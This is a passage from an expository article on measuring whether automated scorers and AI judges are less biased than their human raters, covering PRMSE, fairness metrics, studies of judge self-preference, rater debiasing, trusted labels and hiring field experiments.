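1. Take the average squared difference between the two raters' scores and halve it, which gives the noise variance of a single rater. If the average is 1, the noise variance is 0.5.
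2. Average the two scores for each essay. This halves the noise variance to 0.25. If the averaged scores have a variance of 1.25, the true scores have a variance of 1.25 − 0.25 = 1.
3. Calculate the machine's mean squared error against the averaged scores and subtract the same 0.25. If it is 0.45, the machine's error against the true scores is 0.20.
4. The PRMSE is 1 − 0.20/1 = 0.80.

Without the correction, the machine would seem to explain 64% of the variance in the averaged scores (1 − 0.45/1.25), or 53% of the variance in a single rater's scores (1 − 0.70/1.50). In a simulation by Loukina and colleagues, a machine explained 80% of the variance in the true scores. When its scores were compared with the average of two raters, the figure ranged from 43% to 71%, depending on how noisy the raters were, while the PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

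Loukina and colleagues define an essay's true score, T, as the expected score over an unlimited number of raters. If f is the target, the score the essay deserves, and b is the average error that raters make on that essay, then T = f + b. The correction therefore removes noise but leaves shared bias in the standard used to evaluate the machine. The simulated raters in their study had no shared bias, because their errors averaged zero.

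A machine can get a much lower PRMSE for avoiding the raters' bias than for copying it. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and all raters mark every essay one point too low. A machine that gives every essay the mark it deserves is one point away from every true score, so its PRMSE is 1 − 1/1 = 0, no better than if it gave every essay the raters' average mark. If the raters mark down only group B, which wrote half of the essays, and the variance is still 1, the same machine gets 0.5. In both cases, a machine that copies the bias exactly gets 1.

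In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PRMSE to test four language models on 822 answers from school exams in Massachusetts. GPT-5 reached 0.946 in mathematics but only 0.231 for written expression in English, where Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.668. These estimates may be imprecise because each comes from between 110 and 310 answers, while Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 with two human scores each, or perhaps 500 if the raters agree well.

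Tian and colleagues think GPT-5 may have judged writing by different criteria from those of the human raters. PRMSE can reveal such a difference but not whose criteria are better. In mathematics, an answer key largely determines the correct score, so raters have less room for a shared bias and a high PRMSE is better evidence of accuracy. Casabianca et al. note that there is no widely accepted threshold for using automated scores, so no particular PRMSE value establishes that a machine is good enough.

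### Checking automated scores for group bias

The US-based Educational Testing Service (ETS) maintains RSMTool, a program for evaluating automated scores. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics* describes several fairness measures. One converts each human score to standard deviations from the human average and each machine score to standard deviations from the machine average, then averages the difference between the two within each group. Others calculate how much of the difference between machine and human scores depends on a person's group, with or without matching people on their human score.

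All these measures use human scores as the reference. Suppose two groups of the same size write equally good essays, with a variance of 1 in each group, and raters take one point off every essay by group B. A machine that copies the raters gets a difference of zero for both groups. An accurate machine gets about +0.45 standard deviations for group B and −0.45 for group A, so it seems to favour group B. Matching on the human score doesn't help, because an essay that raters scored 5 deserves 6 if it came from group B but 5 if it came from group A.

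WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* acknowledges that comparing machine and human scores group by group is not enough if the people who supplied the training scores were biased. Simulations can test methods for detecting bias because the researcher knows how much bias the simulated scores contain, whereas the bias in human scores of real essays is unknown. Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022) used simulations this way in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*.

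Tian and colleagues cite an ETS finding that, on a scale from 1 to 6, ChatGPT scored Asian American students' writing 1.1 points lower than human graders did, and white, Black and Hispanic students' writing 0.9 points lower. Most of the 1.1-point gap is there because ChatGPT graded all four groups more harshly than people did. We can't tell from these scores whether the other 0.2 points arose because ChatGPT was unfair to Asian American students or because the human graders were slightly generous to them.

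Researchers can look for signs of bias in the human scores. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (Leong, Roohr and colleagues, 2019), an ETS study, used 1,887 video answers from mock job interviews, each scored by five people. Two other people coded each interviewee's gender, race, age, weight, attractiveness and accent, as well as the visible room. A program given only these codes, and not what the interviewee said, predicted whether an answer had scored above the median with an F1 score of 0.74. Always predicting "above" would have given an F1 score of 0.68, and guessing at random in the right proportions would have given 0.53.

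This suggests, but doesn't prove, that appearance influenced the scores. The codes may correlate with qualities that matter for the job, as Leong and colleagues point out. Each interviewee gave up to eight answers, and the same people appeared in the training and test data, so an unusual combination of codes could identify someone whose other answers the program had already seen. Leong and colleagues also trained a neural network on the videos and found almost no agreement between its predictions and any single code. Concluding that the network was less biased than the raters would require the same comparison for the human scores and evidence that the codes are irrelevant to the job.

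### Two models of how AI judges differ from people

Two statistical models from 2025 go beyond group averages by estimating which features of an answer make an AI judge's ratings differ from human ones.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people's ratings depend on a hidden preference score Z and that an AI judge's ratings depend on

Z_judge = β·Z_human + γ·X,

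where X stands for features such as length or the use of bold text. They fitted this to six AI judges and two collections of chatbot answers that people had rated. For all six judges and both collections, the coefficient for length was negative, which means that people favoured longer answers more than the judges did. People also cared more about creativity in one of the collections. The researchers did not vary these features experimentally, so they caution that the coefficients describe associations, not causes.

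The human score is the zero point here too. Suppose an answer has quality Q and length L, people's hidden score is Q + a·L, and the judge's is β·Q + b·L. Substituting Q = Z_human − a·L gives

Z_judge = β·Z_human + (b − β·a)·L.

The data therefore give only b − β·a, not the two length biases separately. For GPT-4.1, the estimate in one collection was −0.54. If β is 1, this estimate fits two cases equally well: the judge penalises length (b = −0.54) and people are neutral, or the judge is neutral and people overvalue length (a = 0.54). The judge is less biased than the people if a is greater than 0.27. It could even favour long answers, if people favour them more.

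Maia Polo and colleagues recognise that a difference between AI judges and people may come from human bias. They aim to bring AI judges closer to human preferences, so corrections should be relative to people. If both prefer length, removing that preference from the AI judges would make them disagree with people more. They also note that the method can use another reference in place of ordinary human ratings, and its results are then relative to that reference.

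Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, ask whether AI judges favour their own answers. Comparing a judge's scores for its own and others' answers is not enough, since its own may be better. They use the average score from three trained human raters as a measure of quality and fit, in simplified form,

judge's score = constant + β·(human score) + γ·(1 if the answer is its own) + λ·(1 if it comes from a related model).

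In a study of nine models and 5,364 answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings would predict. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from related models.

This conclusion depends on the human scores in two ways. First, noise in those scores can make a real difference in quality look like favouritism. Suppose only 60% of the variance in the human scores reflects real quality, and a judge's own answers are 0.05 points better than the rest. The regression then corrects for only 0.03 of this difference, and the other 0.02 looks like favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues say that 0.02 is comparable to the effects they found, and acknowledge that noise in human ratings can inflate the estimates.

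The other is shared bias. The researchers assume that human ratings are unbiased and that people and AI judges share any systematic preference other than favouritism. If people disliked GPT-4o's style for reasons unrelated to quality, a judge that rated GPT-4o's answers correctly would seem to favour them. As a check, the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges of a different family and got similar results. The results are therefore less likely to come from a dislike that only the human raters had, but they could still come from one that the other AI judges share.

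In their data, AI judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association practically disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Longer answers may really have been better, or people and AI judges may have overvalued length equally.

### Applying these methods to the two dialects

In the dialect example, all raters read the comments in the same way and differ only by careless slips. Two raters disagree about 18% of comments. An evaluator who assumes that raters differ only by slips can work out from this rate that each label has a 10% chance of being a slip. A severity analysis would correctly find that no rater is harsher than another in either dialect.

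PRMSE needs no correct answers, so the evaluator can calculate it too. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the true score is 0.9 for the 300 comments that raters read as offensive and 0.1 for the other 700.

| | PRMSE | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rater | 0.33 | 82% | 20 points |
| Imitator | 0.93 | 90% | 25 points |
| Accurate model | 0.33 | 100% | 0 points |

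The accurate model scores no higher than one careless rater. But a rater's slips are scattered over all 1,000 comments, whereas the model disagrees with the majority on only 100, all in dialect B and all in the same direction. The evaluator can find these comments without knowing who is right about them. Someone who knows dialect B would then need to judge only those 100 to learn whether the model or the majority is more accurate.

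## Can better-made labels serve as the reference?

Li and Cai's proof implies that labels from ordinary raters can't settle the question without some trusted information. One way to get that information is to make better labels, either by changing the conditions under which people judge or by paying experts to judge a few items very carefully. The new labels then serve as the reference, so the result depends on whether they are less biased than the ordinary ones.

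### Training the raters

Most research on debiasing uses problems with known answers, so researchers can see whether the training worked. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a single training session on six biases, including confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what you already believe). Participants either watched a 30-minute video about three of the biases or played a 60-minute computer game that added practice and feedback on their own mistakes. Bias fell by at least 32% immediately after the games and at least 19% after the videos. Two months or more later, it was still at least 24% lower for the games and 19% lower for the videos. Rewards for accuracy are less dependable, and Morewedge and colleagues warn that larger incentives can make a bias worse if people don't know how they are biased.

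People might use such training only when they know that someone is testing them, so Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, hid the test in an ordinary business course. The 290 students had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. They had to compare two graphs to see that the engine would almost certainly fail. Most students in both groups wrongly chose to race, but the share was 72.2% among those who had not yet played one of the games and 58.8% among those who had. That is a relative reduction of about 19%, although the paper's abstract gives 29%. Students who had trained at least six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had trained within the previous 11 days, but there were only 57 of them.

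Other studies suggest that short training usually has a small effect. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, pooled 41 randomised trials and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. They rated the risk of bias as high or unclear in every trial they reviewed, and could not tell how well the improvement carries over outside the classroom. Longer courses may help more. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, report that a semester of training produced improvements of more than 0.8 standard deviations, which lasted up to 16 months, but did not reduce the gambler's fallacy.

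For labelling, the size of the training's effect matters more than how long it lasts, because an evaluator can train raters just before they start. But most of this training targets errors of reasoning, and a lesson on confirmation bias doesn't give raters the knowledge they lack when they misread a dialect.

### Changing what raters see

Another approach is to hide the information that triggers a bias, such as an applicant's name. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) cites an argument that removing cues to race reduces bias in crowdfunding. It also cites research showing that doctors are more likely to rely on biased shortcuts when they are short of time or have too much to think about, and that standard protocols can counteract racial bias in their decisions. These findings are good reasons to give raters more time and a fixed list of questions,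 but we can't tell from them how much less biased the labels would be.

Hiding information also can't help when raters react to something in the item itself, such as a comment's dialect, which can't be removed without rewriting the comment. Raters may then need more information, and Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets. They told one group of raters each tweet's likely dialect and asked them to treat it as a clue to the author's race. They asked a second group to consider the author's likely race, and gave a control group neither instruction. Five people in each group labelled each tweet. The table shows how often raters answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

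| | Could offend someone | Offends the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Told the likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Asked to consider the author's race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Raters had the information in front of them as they worked, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last without it. That would not matter to an evaluator who can show raters the information with every item.

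### Advisers and debates

An AI system can also help raters with questions they find too hard. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions two AI debaters argued for opposite answers, and in others a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

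Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Sceptics improved by 7 points with debate and by 5 with the adviser, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. A single assistant is therefore a poor way to debias raters unless it is already known to be right.

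Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with little-known scientific topics. They recruited human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debates and 8% after.

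Both studies collected final answers straight after the debate, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts. The human judges in the newer study were still wrong 42% of the time. Labels made after a debate may be less biased than ordinary ones, but they are not accurate enough to treat as correct.

### Do the new labels move towards the model?

Imperfect labels can still be useful, because they may show the direction of the raters' errors. An evaluator could randomly assign raters to label the same items under ordinary or debiased conditions, then compare both sets of labels with the model's. The debiased labels should be closer to the model's than the ordinary labels are if the raters share a bias that the model lacks, and further away if the model has learned that bias.

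In the dialect example, suppose a lesson on dialect B removes some of the misreadings but none of the careless slips. The table shows how often each model agrees with a single rater.

| Misreadings removed | Accurate model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 90% |
| A quarter | 84% | 88% |
| Half | 86% | 86% |
| All | 90% | 82% |

When the lesson removes a quarter of the misreadings, the imitator still agrees with raters more often than the accurate model does, so using the debiased labels as the reference would rank the imitator above the accurate model. The change from the first row is more informative than the ranking, because it shows that the labels have moved towards the accurate model and away from the imitator.

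The group working under ordinary conditions is essential because raters would change many labels even without debiasing. Suppose a rater reconsidered the 180 comments on which the rater and the accurate model disagree. Half of those disagreements come from slips, most of which the rater would not repeat, so about 90 of the 180 labels would change to the model's answer. The evaluator should also hide the model's answers, since people tend to move towards an answer they have seen.

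A shift in raters' labels towards a model's doesn't show that the model is less biased than the raters, because the model may have overcorrected. A lenient model might be accurate in dialect A but flag nothing in dialect B, missing every offensive comment there. If the lesson removed half of the misreadings, this model's agreement with raters would still rise from 74% to 78%, as large a gain as the accurate model's.

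A stricter test is whether debiasing brings the raters' gap in flag rates below the midpoint between their original gap and the model's. For the accurate model, that midpoint is 8 points. If the raters' gap drops from 16 points to below 8 without falling below the true gap, the true gap must also be below 8, and the model is less biased than the ordinary raters. To achieve this, the lesson would have to remove more than half of the misreadings. The lenient model has a gap of −20, so its midpoint is −2. The raters' gap would not fall that far even if they stopped misreading comments altogether, so the lenient model would fail.

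This reasoning fails if the debiased gap is smaller than the true gap. Careless mistakes can make it smaller, because they shrink gaps in flag rates, but overcorrection is a more serious problem.

### Raters who guess what the evaluator wants

Raters who are told an author's dialect or race may guess which answer the evaluator hopes for. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their raters. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns of the opposite effect, that drawing attention to an author's background could strengthen a rater's prejudices.

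A lower flag rate alone doesn't show whether raters understand a dialect better or only want to seem tolerant. Raters in the example flag 210 of the 500 comments in dialect B. If they learned to read half of the misread comments correctly, they would drop 40 flags, all on inoffensive comments. If they only wanted to seem tolerant, they might drop 40 flags at random. Either way, the flag rate would fall from 42% to 34%, much like the fall Sap and colleagues observed. But the raters would still catch 90 of the 100 offensive comments in the first case, and only about 73 in the second.

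An evaluator could therefore include some clearly offensive comments in dialect B and check that raters still flag them. The evaluator could also label some comments with the wrong dialect. If raters became more lenient towards dialect A comments labelled "dialect B" too, they would be reacting to the label rather than understanding the words better.

It also helps to choose an intervention that doesn't suggest an answer. A glossary that covers both dialects, extra time, or a debate that gives both sides equal space is better in this respect than a reminder about prejudice. The test still assumes that the intervention moves labels towards the target. If the disputed comments really are offensive, an intervention that persuades raters to stop flagging them makes the labels worse, and the test would then favour the wrong model.

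### Estimating the raters' bias from trusted labels

Trusted labels allow a more direct comparison. The evaluator can score the model on the trusted items and, if possible, have the ordinary raters label the same items. Getting both sets of judgments is often impractical because the raters have left or because the experts and raters judged different cases. Dong and colleagues propose a method for these situations that uses a model's tendency to absorb its labellers' bias to estimate how biased they were.

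1. For each rater, train a model to predict that rater's labels. This model serves as a copy of the rater.
2. Remove the bias that training added. For each group, adjust the copy's threshold for saying "yes" until the number of its positive labels, divided by the number of the rater's, is the same in every group.
3. Run the adjusted copy on the trusted items to estimate what the rater would have said about them.
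4. Compare those answers with the trusted labels. The copy's gap in error rates between groups is the estimate of the rater's gap.

Dong and colleagues describe the ratio in step 2 as recall divided by precision. Recall is the share of the rater's positive labels that the copy reproduces, and precision is the share of the copy's positive labels that the rater also gave. Both shares have the same numerator, the number of positive labels the rater and the copy have in common, so it cancels and leaves the copy's number of positive labels divided by the rater's.

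The dialect example shows why the adjustment matters. A copy that learned only the predictable part of a rater's behaviour would be the imitator, which has a wider gap in false positive rates than the rater.

| | Flags in A | Flags in B | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 130 | 210 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Copy before adjustment | 100 | 200 | 0% | 25% | 25 points |
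| Copy after adjustment | 130 | 210 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 20 points |

To match the rater's totals, the adjusted copy has to flag 30 more comments in dialect A and 10 more in dialect B. Since it can't predict slips, it picks these at random from the comments that raters read as inoffensive. Its false positive rate is 2.5 points too low in both dialects, so the gap between them is correct.

Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky give a proof in an earlier version of the work, *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, which aimed only to rank raters by their bias. If c is the common ratio from step 2, they show that, within each group,

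copy's true positive rate = c × rater's true positive rate.

Sensitivity is also called the true positive rate. If c is 1, the copy and the rater have the same gap. If c has any other value, every rater's gap changes by the same factor, so the ranking is still correct.

The proof assumes that once we know the rater's label for an item, the correct answer doesn't help predict the copy's label, and that the same holds with the copy and the rater swapped. Noise can violate this assumption. In dialect A, a copy that doesn't reproduce the rater's slips is much more likely to repeat a rater's flag if the comment really is offensive. The estimated gap is still right in the example only because offensive comments are equally common in both dialects and raters catch the same share of them in each. The method also requires that the trusted items come from the same population as the rater's items, and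 that the copy has access to whatever influenced the rater.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets about income, credit defaults, promotions and hospital readmissions. They simulated ten raters who recognised about 95% of the men who deserved a positive label, but between 54% and 90% of the women. On the hospital data, with 20% positive cases, the method's estimates of these gaps were off by 8 points on average with 100 trusted labels and by 5 points with 400. Estimates based on how often each rater said "yes" to men and to women were off by 15 points. Estimates from comparing the raters with a model trained only on the trusted labels were off by 10 to 14 points, depending on the number of labels. On some of the other data, this model-based comparison did about as well as the method Dong and colleagues tested.

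These simulated raters were machine learning models with altered thresholds or weights, which probably made them easier to copy than human raters. An average error of 5 points is small enough to detect a 20-point gap, but too large to tell whether a model's 17-point gap is narrower than the raters' 20-point gap.

### Combining a few trusted labels with many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for using cheap labels without inheriting their bias. The cheap labels can come from raters or from a model. To estimate an average, such as the share of comments that are offensive, it calculates

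estimate = average cheap label over all items + average of (trusted label − cheap label) over the trusted items.

The second term measures the bias of the cheap labels and removes it. In dialect B, the majority vote flags 40% of comments. In a random sample with trusted labels, the trusted rate would be about 20 points lower, so the estimate is 40% − 20% = 20%, which is correct. This correction works however biased the cheap labels are, provided the trusted items are a random sample and their labels are right.

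Cheap labels make the estimate more precise, but a bias shared by the raters reduces this benefit, so the number of expensive trusted labels needed is highest where that bias is worst. With many cheap labels, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on how much the difference between the trusted and cheap labels varies. In dialect A the majority vote is always right, so the difference is always zero and a few trusted labels are enough. In dialect B the difference is −1 for a fifth of the comments and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. The trusted labels on their own have the same variance, so the cheap labels add no precision. Giving the cheap labels half their normal weight in both terms would reduce the variance to 0.10, and over a third fewer trusted labels would be needed.

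### How many trusted labels does it take?

Suppose the raters have a false positive rate of 30% in dialect B and the model has one of 25%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model and the raters judge separate samples, each sample must contain about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

comments that are truly inoffensive. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the significance level and the 80% chance. The second bracket contains the variances of the two rates. If 80% of comments are inoffensive, experts would have to label about 1,560 comments for each sample.

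Comparing gaps between dialects takes more comments, because each gap is the difference between two uncertain rates. Suppose the false positive rate in dialect A is 10% for both the raters and the model, and in the other dialect it is 30% for the raters and 25% for the model. The raters' gap is then 20 points and the model's is 15. Detecting that difference takes about 1,800 inoffensive comments in each of four samples, or 7,200 in total.

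An evaluator can save most of this work by having the model and the raters judge the same comments. Suppose the raters alone flag 7.5% of the inoffensive comments in dialect B, and the model alone flags 2.5%. The difference is still 5 points, but about 300 inoffensive comments are now enough. Experts can also skip the comments on which the model and the raters agree, because these add the same number of false flags to both. The experts should not know which answer came from the model.

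### Training on the trusted labels

Developers can also use trusted labels to make a model less biased. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* reports an experiment with online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The researchers treated the human labels as clean. To create biased labels, they trained models to imitate the human labels and stopped training early. These models exaggerated the link between toxicity and mentions of certain groups. The final training set had 46,232 clean labels and 878,620 biased ones.

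The most accurate approach was to train on everything and then continue training on the clean labels alone. It scored 94.9% on a scale where 50% is guessing, while a model trained only on the clean labels scored about 94.2%. But the clean-only model was slightly less biased on one important measure. The researchers took pairs of non-toxic comments, one of which mentioned a particular group, and counted how often the model gave the comment mentioning the group the higher toxicity score. An unbiased model would do so half of the time. The clean-only model did so 67.7% of the time, and every approach that also used the biased labels did worse, including one that did so 68.2% of the time.

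The difference between the approaches is much smaller than the bias they share. That shared bias may come partly from the "clean" labels, which the researchers describe as less biased, not unbiased. When the researchers made the biased labels slightly more accurate, the benefit of the extra training on clean labels fell from 0.6 points to 0.1.

In this experiment, a model trained to imitate people was more biased than they were, but only by the standard of their own labels. An evaluator who uses trusted labels as evidence that a model is less biased than its raters needs some reason to think that the people who made those labels are also less biased than the raters.

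### Who shows that the experts are less biased?

Expertise reduces bias but doesn't remove it. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*) tested more than half of the analysts who assess national risks for one European country. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than master's students, both in their own field and outside it. Both groups showed less bias after a 40-minute training session, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Even after training, the analysts gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions on average. They also tended to think they were less biased than other people, but those who believed this most strongly were not less biased.

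Choosing experts by background isn't enough either. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found no significant difference in how offensive Black and white raters thought tweets in African American English were. But in a second part of the study, conservative raters found such tweets more offensive.

One response is to define the experts as correct. Dong and colleagues suggest that a panel of senior recruiters with unlimited time could set the standard for an organisation's hiring. The organisation could then show that a model is closer to its considered judgment than its hurried recruiters are. This may be all the organisation needs, but it won't persuade an applicant who thinks the senior recruiters are prejudiced.

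An evaluator can sometimes test whether the experts understand the words of a comment in dialect B, which is much less open to dispute than whether the comment is offensive. The evaluator could ask the experts to paraphrase comments and have speakers of the dialect check the paraphrases. This wouldn't show that the experts' standards are fair, but it could rule out the misreadings in the example.

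The experts also don't have to be unbiased. To rank the accurate model above the majority vote, they only need to be right about more than half of the 100 comments on which the two disagree. But all the ordinary raters got these comments wrong, and experts who learned the same habits could get them wrong too.

Expert panels often discuss cases until they agree, which can hide useful disagreement. Carro and colleagues found that group discussion after watching a debate did not make people more accurate. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Recording each expert's answer before any discussion is therefore safer.

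If a second panel checks the experts, that panel needs checking too. When a judgment is also a prediction, such as whether an applicant will do a job well, an evaluator can instead wait for the outcome and check the experts, the raters and the model against it.

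## What can later outcomes show?

An outcome can settle what more labels can't, because it doesn't come from the raters. A bank can see whether a borrower repaid and a court can see whether a defendant turned up, whatever anyone predicted. Write a rater's or model's prediction as f + e, where f is the target and e is the error. The outcome is f + u, where u is luck and anything else that separates the outcome from the target. The mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes is then

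mean of e² + mean of u² − 2 × mean of e·u.

If u averages zero and is unrelated to the errors, the last term is zero and luck adds the same amount to every score. If the raters have a mean squared error of 4, the model has 3 and luck adds 10, the scores are 14 and 13, still in the right order. Bias towards a group can also be measured by subtracting the group's average outcome from the average prediction for it. Moving the raters' shared error into the target would leave every label the same but change the outcomes.

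The outcome is now the reference point, so the comparison can be wrong if u is related to the errors of the raters or the model. This can happen when outcomes exist only for selected people, or when the outcome is itself biased.

### A task with an answer for every item

Neither problem arises in a quiz that *The New York Times* published in March 2021. It showed readers a street-level photograph of a neighbourhood and asked whether most voters there had chosen Donald Trump or Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. In *Trucks Don't Mean Trump*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues (2022) analysed 16,135,392 guesses about 10,000 images. They trained a neural network on 52,025 other images and the matching election results, then combined its predictions with the share of readers who guessed Trump. They used the combined model to estimate the best guess anyone could make from a photograph,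 and tested it on 2,000 images they had set aside.

| | Accuracy | Loss compared with the next row | Name of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reader | 62.7% | 8.0 points | Variance |
| Majority of readers | 70.7% | 4.5 points | Bias |
| Combined model | 75.2% | 24.8 points | Noise |
| Election results | 100% | – | – |

"Variance" here is disagreement between readers, which a majority vote removes. "Noise" is unavoidable error, because a photograph doesn't reveal how people voted. "Bias" is the accuracy the majority loses by misjudging what the photographs show. The 4.5 points of bias are a minimum, since a better model would move some of the loss from noise to bias.

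Readers guessed Trump 53.8% of the time, but he won only 44.9% of the neighbourhoods in the test. This general lean explains less than a third of the bias. When the researchers raised the share of guesses needed to call a neighbourhood for Trump, so that the number called for him matched the number he won, the majority's accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

Particular features also misled readers. In 21 images, more than 60% of readers guessed Trump while the model gave him less than a 20% chance. Trump had won only four of the 21 neighbourhoods. Pickup trucks appeared in 15 of the 21 images, compared with 41 of 100 images chosen at random. Readers gave trucks too much weight, though trucks may still be a sign of Trump voters.

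The model was therefore right in 17 of these 21 strong disagreements, which the readers' guesses alone could not have shown. However, the network was trained on election results, and the combined model also used the readers' guesses. A model trained only on those guesses would probably have copied their bias. When the researchers trained a network to predict the share of readers who guessed Trump, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the actual shares.

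### How a recruiter's lapses can reveal bias

A firm learns how well job applicants do only if someone picks them. A model trained on the firm's records may copy the recruiters' bias or correct it, and *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) derives a condition for when it does each. In the paper's setup, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Type 1 candidates are more likely to pass the interview, but the recruiter prefers Type 0. The recruiter's choices also vary at random, perhaps with mood or the weather, so Type 1 candidates get a share q of the interviews, where q is at most half. A developer then trains an algorithm to predict who received an offer, and counts candidates without an interview as failures.

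Let p₁ and p₀ be the chances that candidates of each type would pass. In the records, a share q·p₁ of Type 1 candidates and (1 − q)·p₀ of Type 0 candidates received offers. The algorithm always picks the type with the larger share, so it picks Type 1 only if

q·p₁ > (1 − q)·p₀.

If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 40%, q has to be above 40%.

| Share of interviews for Type 1 (q) | Type 1 with offers | Type 0 with offers | Algorithm picks | Recruiter's pass rate | Algorithm's pass rate |
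|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 28% | Type 0 | 46% | 40% |
| 45% | 27% | 22% | Type 1 | 49% | 60% |

In the first row, the algorithm turns the recruiter's preference into a fixed rule and does worse than the recruiter, because the recruiter's lapses gave some Type 1 candidates a chance. In the second row, noise that a model would otherwise average out acts as an accidental experiment. The algorithm now picks the right type, although it still underestimates the difference (27 to 22 instead of 60 to 40). A more harmful bias takes less noise to correct. If the pass rates were 80% and 20%, any q above 20% would be enough to correct it.

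Agreement with past decisions is also a poor guide to whether a model is less biased than the people who made them. If the biased recruiter is perfectly consistent, the algorithm fits the records perfectly and copies the whole bias. Cowgill shows that records noisy enough for an algorithm to correct a bias are also harder to fit. Experts may therefore provide worse training data than other people if they are more consistent.

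The condition is hard to meet because the developer counts people who weren't interviewed as failures. A developer who knows who was interviewed can instead divide offers by interviews. With enough cases, this gives 60% and 40%, however rarely the recruiter picks Type 1. Both approaches assume that the recruiter's lapses are unrelated to how good the particular candidate is.

### An experiment with blind interviewers

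Cowgill also tested an algorithm at a large company hiring software engineers. Its developers had trained it on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive an offer. It therefore learned from interview results as well as recruiters' choices, so the experiment doesn't test a model that only imitates its raters.

The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved the roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Each approved applicant had an equal chance of being randomly assigned to go straight to an interview or to the company's human screeners as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment, and the screeners who assessed the second group did not know what the algorithm had recommended.

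About 50% of the applicants the algorithm approved got an interview under the usual procedure. When the algorithm could override the screeners, about 80% did, and most of the others had withdrawn. The extra 30% were applicants the screeners would have rejected. Cowgill estimates their pass rate by dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews. For every 100 approved applicants, there were about 11 extra offers from 30 extra interviews, a pass rate of 37%.

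These applicants were 14% more likely to receive an offer than those both the algorithm and the screeners approved, and 18% more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judging by the lines of code they added and deleted. The algorithm also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious universities and people without a referral.

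This is good evidence that the screeners rejected some strong applicants, but the paper is an unfinished draft. Cowgill writes that the extra applicants also passed more often than those whom only the screeners approved. This comparison is more relevant, but he leaves the size of the difference blank. The section on whether noise in past decisions explains the gains is empty.

The interviewers did not know whether the algorithm or a screener had picked an applicant, so they could not favour either. But they met the applicant in person, so prejudice against a group could still have affected their judgement. Such prejudice would probably have made the algorithm look worse, since the algorithm led the company to hire more women and minority applicants.

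Hiding the algorithm's choice from the screeners was just as important. Among applicants who didn't withdraw, screeners agreed with 60% of the algorithm's approvals when they didn't know its choice and 85% when they did. An evaluator who had asked the informed screeners would have found much less disagreement to investigate.

An algorithm's weights don't show whether it is less biased than people. An algorithm may mark applicants down for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if human screeners penalise inexperience more. Cowgill reports that the algorithm's weight for a characteristic often had the opposite sign from the algorithm's effect on applicants with that characteristic.

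A more recent field experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found several cognitive biases in recruiters' assessments but not in an AI system's. They suggest that the AI picks up soft skills that people overlook. This fits Cowgill's results, in which interviewers rated the candidates the algorithm chose higher for leadership and cultural fit but not for general aptitude.

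### Exploring on purpose

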